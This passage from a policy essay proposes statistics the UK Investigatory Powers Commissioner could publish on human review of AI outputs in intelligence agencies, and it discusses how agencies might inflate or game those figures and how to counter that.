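The third row is included because an average can hide a bad result. Suppose the largest agency produces 70% of the high-risk outputs and checks 95% of them, the next produces 20% and checks 90%, and the smallest produces 10% and checks 35%. Overall coverage is 88%, even though the smallest agency uses most of its high-risk outputs without checking them. The commissioner can publish the lowest figure without naming the agency. With only three agencies, people will guess which it is, but even a correct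 guess wouldn't identify the tool or the targets.

Each measure needs someone to verify it and has details that should stay in the classified version.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can't show | Who should verify it | What stays classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses by risk | Whether risky uses are increasing | Uses that nobody registered | The commissioner, by looking for unlisted tools | Names, suppliers and purposes |
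| Review coverage | How often someone checked an output before its use | How careful the check was | The commissioner, by sampling logged reviews | Volumes by agency and tool |
| Detection rate | How many planted errors reviewers catch | Types of error that the testers didn't plant | Technical experts from outside the agency | Results by language, tool and team |
| False override rate | Whether reviewers reject too many correct outputs | How much harm those rejections did | A specialist who did not do the original review | The test items |
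| AI-related errors | Mistakes that someone found and traced to AI | Mistakes that nobody noticed | The commissioner, by comparing them with corrected intelligence reports | The people and operations affected |
| Recommendations | Whether agencies respond | Whether the changes worked | The commissioner, by testing again before closing them | Descriptions of weaknesses that an adversary could exploit |

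IPCO could publish a page on human review of AI without a new law. The Act requires the annual report to include statistics on the use of investigatory powers, the results of that use and information about errors. It doesn't mention human review of AI, but the Commissioner can add subjects to the report.

In the first year, many of the entries would probably be "not measured". The commissioner should publish the page anyway. The public should know if an agency says a person checks its translation tool's results but, after three years of using the tool, has not measured how many errors its reviewers catch.

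### Figures from agencies and figures from the commissioner

The specimen has a column for sources because a number from an agency's own log deserves less trust than one a commissioner has measured. Even an honest agency can supply a wrong number. IPCO collects some of its statistics from public authorities by questionnaire, and it found possible double-counting and inconsistent reporting in their returns for 2022 and 2023. It has since corrected the totals.

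Agencies can also mislead their overseers in more serious ways, as MI5 did in the Agent X case. IPCO quotes Leveson's warning that failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

A commissioner can check some figures by sampling. In the specimen, review coverage is 88% according to the agencies' logs. Suppose inspectors take a random sample of 300 outputs marked as reviewed and, in 24 of them (8%), find no sign that the reviewer opened the source. The better estimate of coverage is then 81% (0.88 × 0.92), or between about 78% and 83% allowing for chance. Checking the sample would take 50 hours at ten minutes per output. The commissioner could publish both percentages, and readers could judge from the seven-point gap how far to trust the log.

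This method still depends on the agency to supply the log. If an analyst pastes a translation into a report without registering it, no sample from the log will include it. Inspectors should therefore also take some finished reports and warrant applications and trace the AI outputs in them back to a review.

The detection rate is the figure a commissioner has most reason to measure independently. The agency's specialists would still have to help, since few outsiders know the languages and systems well enough to write realistic errors for the test. But the specialists could write more errors than the test needs and let the commissioner choose which ones to use.

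### How the figures could mislead

Publishing a figure gives managers a reason to improve it without improving the work it measures. Suppose the 12 high-risk uses in the specimen produce equal numbers of outputs, and reviewers check 95% of the outputs from ten of them but only 53% from the other two. Coverage of high-risk outputs is then 88%. If the agencies reclassify those two uses as medium-risk, coverage rises to 95%, even though reviewers check no additional outputs.

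How authorities label applications also affects IPCO's existing work. In 2024, they graded a growing number of communications data applications as "Priority 2", which is meant only for urgent operational needs, and this put pressure on IPCO's resources. Applicants may have believed their cases were urgent, but anyone who wants a quick answer has a reason to choose the faster category.

The commissioner can make this gaming harder by approving every change of risk level and publishing how many uses moved to a lower level. It also helps to publish the false override rate beside the detection rate, because it is hard to improve both by cheating. No agency should have a target for the number of errors it reports, because the easiest way to meet it is to report fewer.

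Small samples can make results misleading even when everyone is honest. In the specimen, the detection rate rose from 70% to 78%, but the margin of error on the rise is about 7.5 points, so the true improvement could be close to zero. Differences between analysts could widen the margin further. If the smallest agency faced 40 of the planted errors and caught 24, its detection rate would be 60%, with a confidence interval of about 45–74%. A newspaper could easily use that figure to call the agency Britain's worst.

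The commissioner could combine three years of results for each agency before publishing them. This makes the estimate more precise and hides details that an adversary might want. But it would also make a sudden failure in the latest year less visible, so the commissioner should give the annual figures to ministers and Parliament's intelligence committee in the classified version of the report.

Agencies may also define AI differently, and one with a narrow definition would appear to use less of it. Counts can differ even within one report. IPCO's chapter on confidential information lists 11 applications to identify journalistic sources through communications data for 2024, while the report's main statistical table lists 13, perhaps because the figures came from different records. IPCO could set a single counting rule for AI and print it under the table. If the rule changed, IPCO could recalculate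 earlier years or mark a break in the series. Even with a common rule, a commissioner shouldn't rank agencies by detection rate, because one may work with clear documents and another with noisy phone calls in a rare dialect.

Good numbers could reassure people too much. Ministers tend to present oversight reports in the best light. Starmer told Parliament that the 2024 report was "positive" about the use of investigatory powers, and did not specify any of the concerns Leveson had raised. A future minister could quote the specimen's 88% and 78% to imply that AI errors were under control.

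A commissioner could counter this by also publishing the share of all errors that human review misses. If reviewers really check 81% of the outputs and catch 78% of the errors in those, they catch about 63% of all errors and miss more than a third, assuming that errors are equally common in checked and unchecked outputs. The real share missed could be higher, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and none of these figures covers important messages that the software never selected. A minister would find it harder to leave out a sentence saying this directly under the table than a warning 40 pages later.
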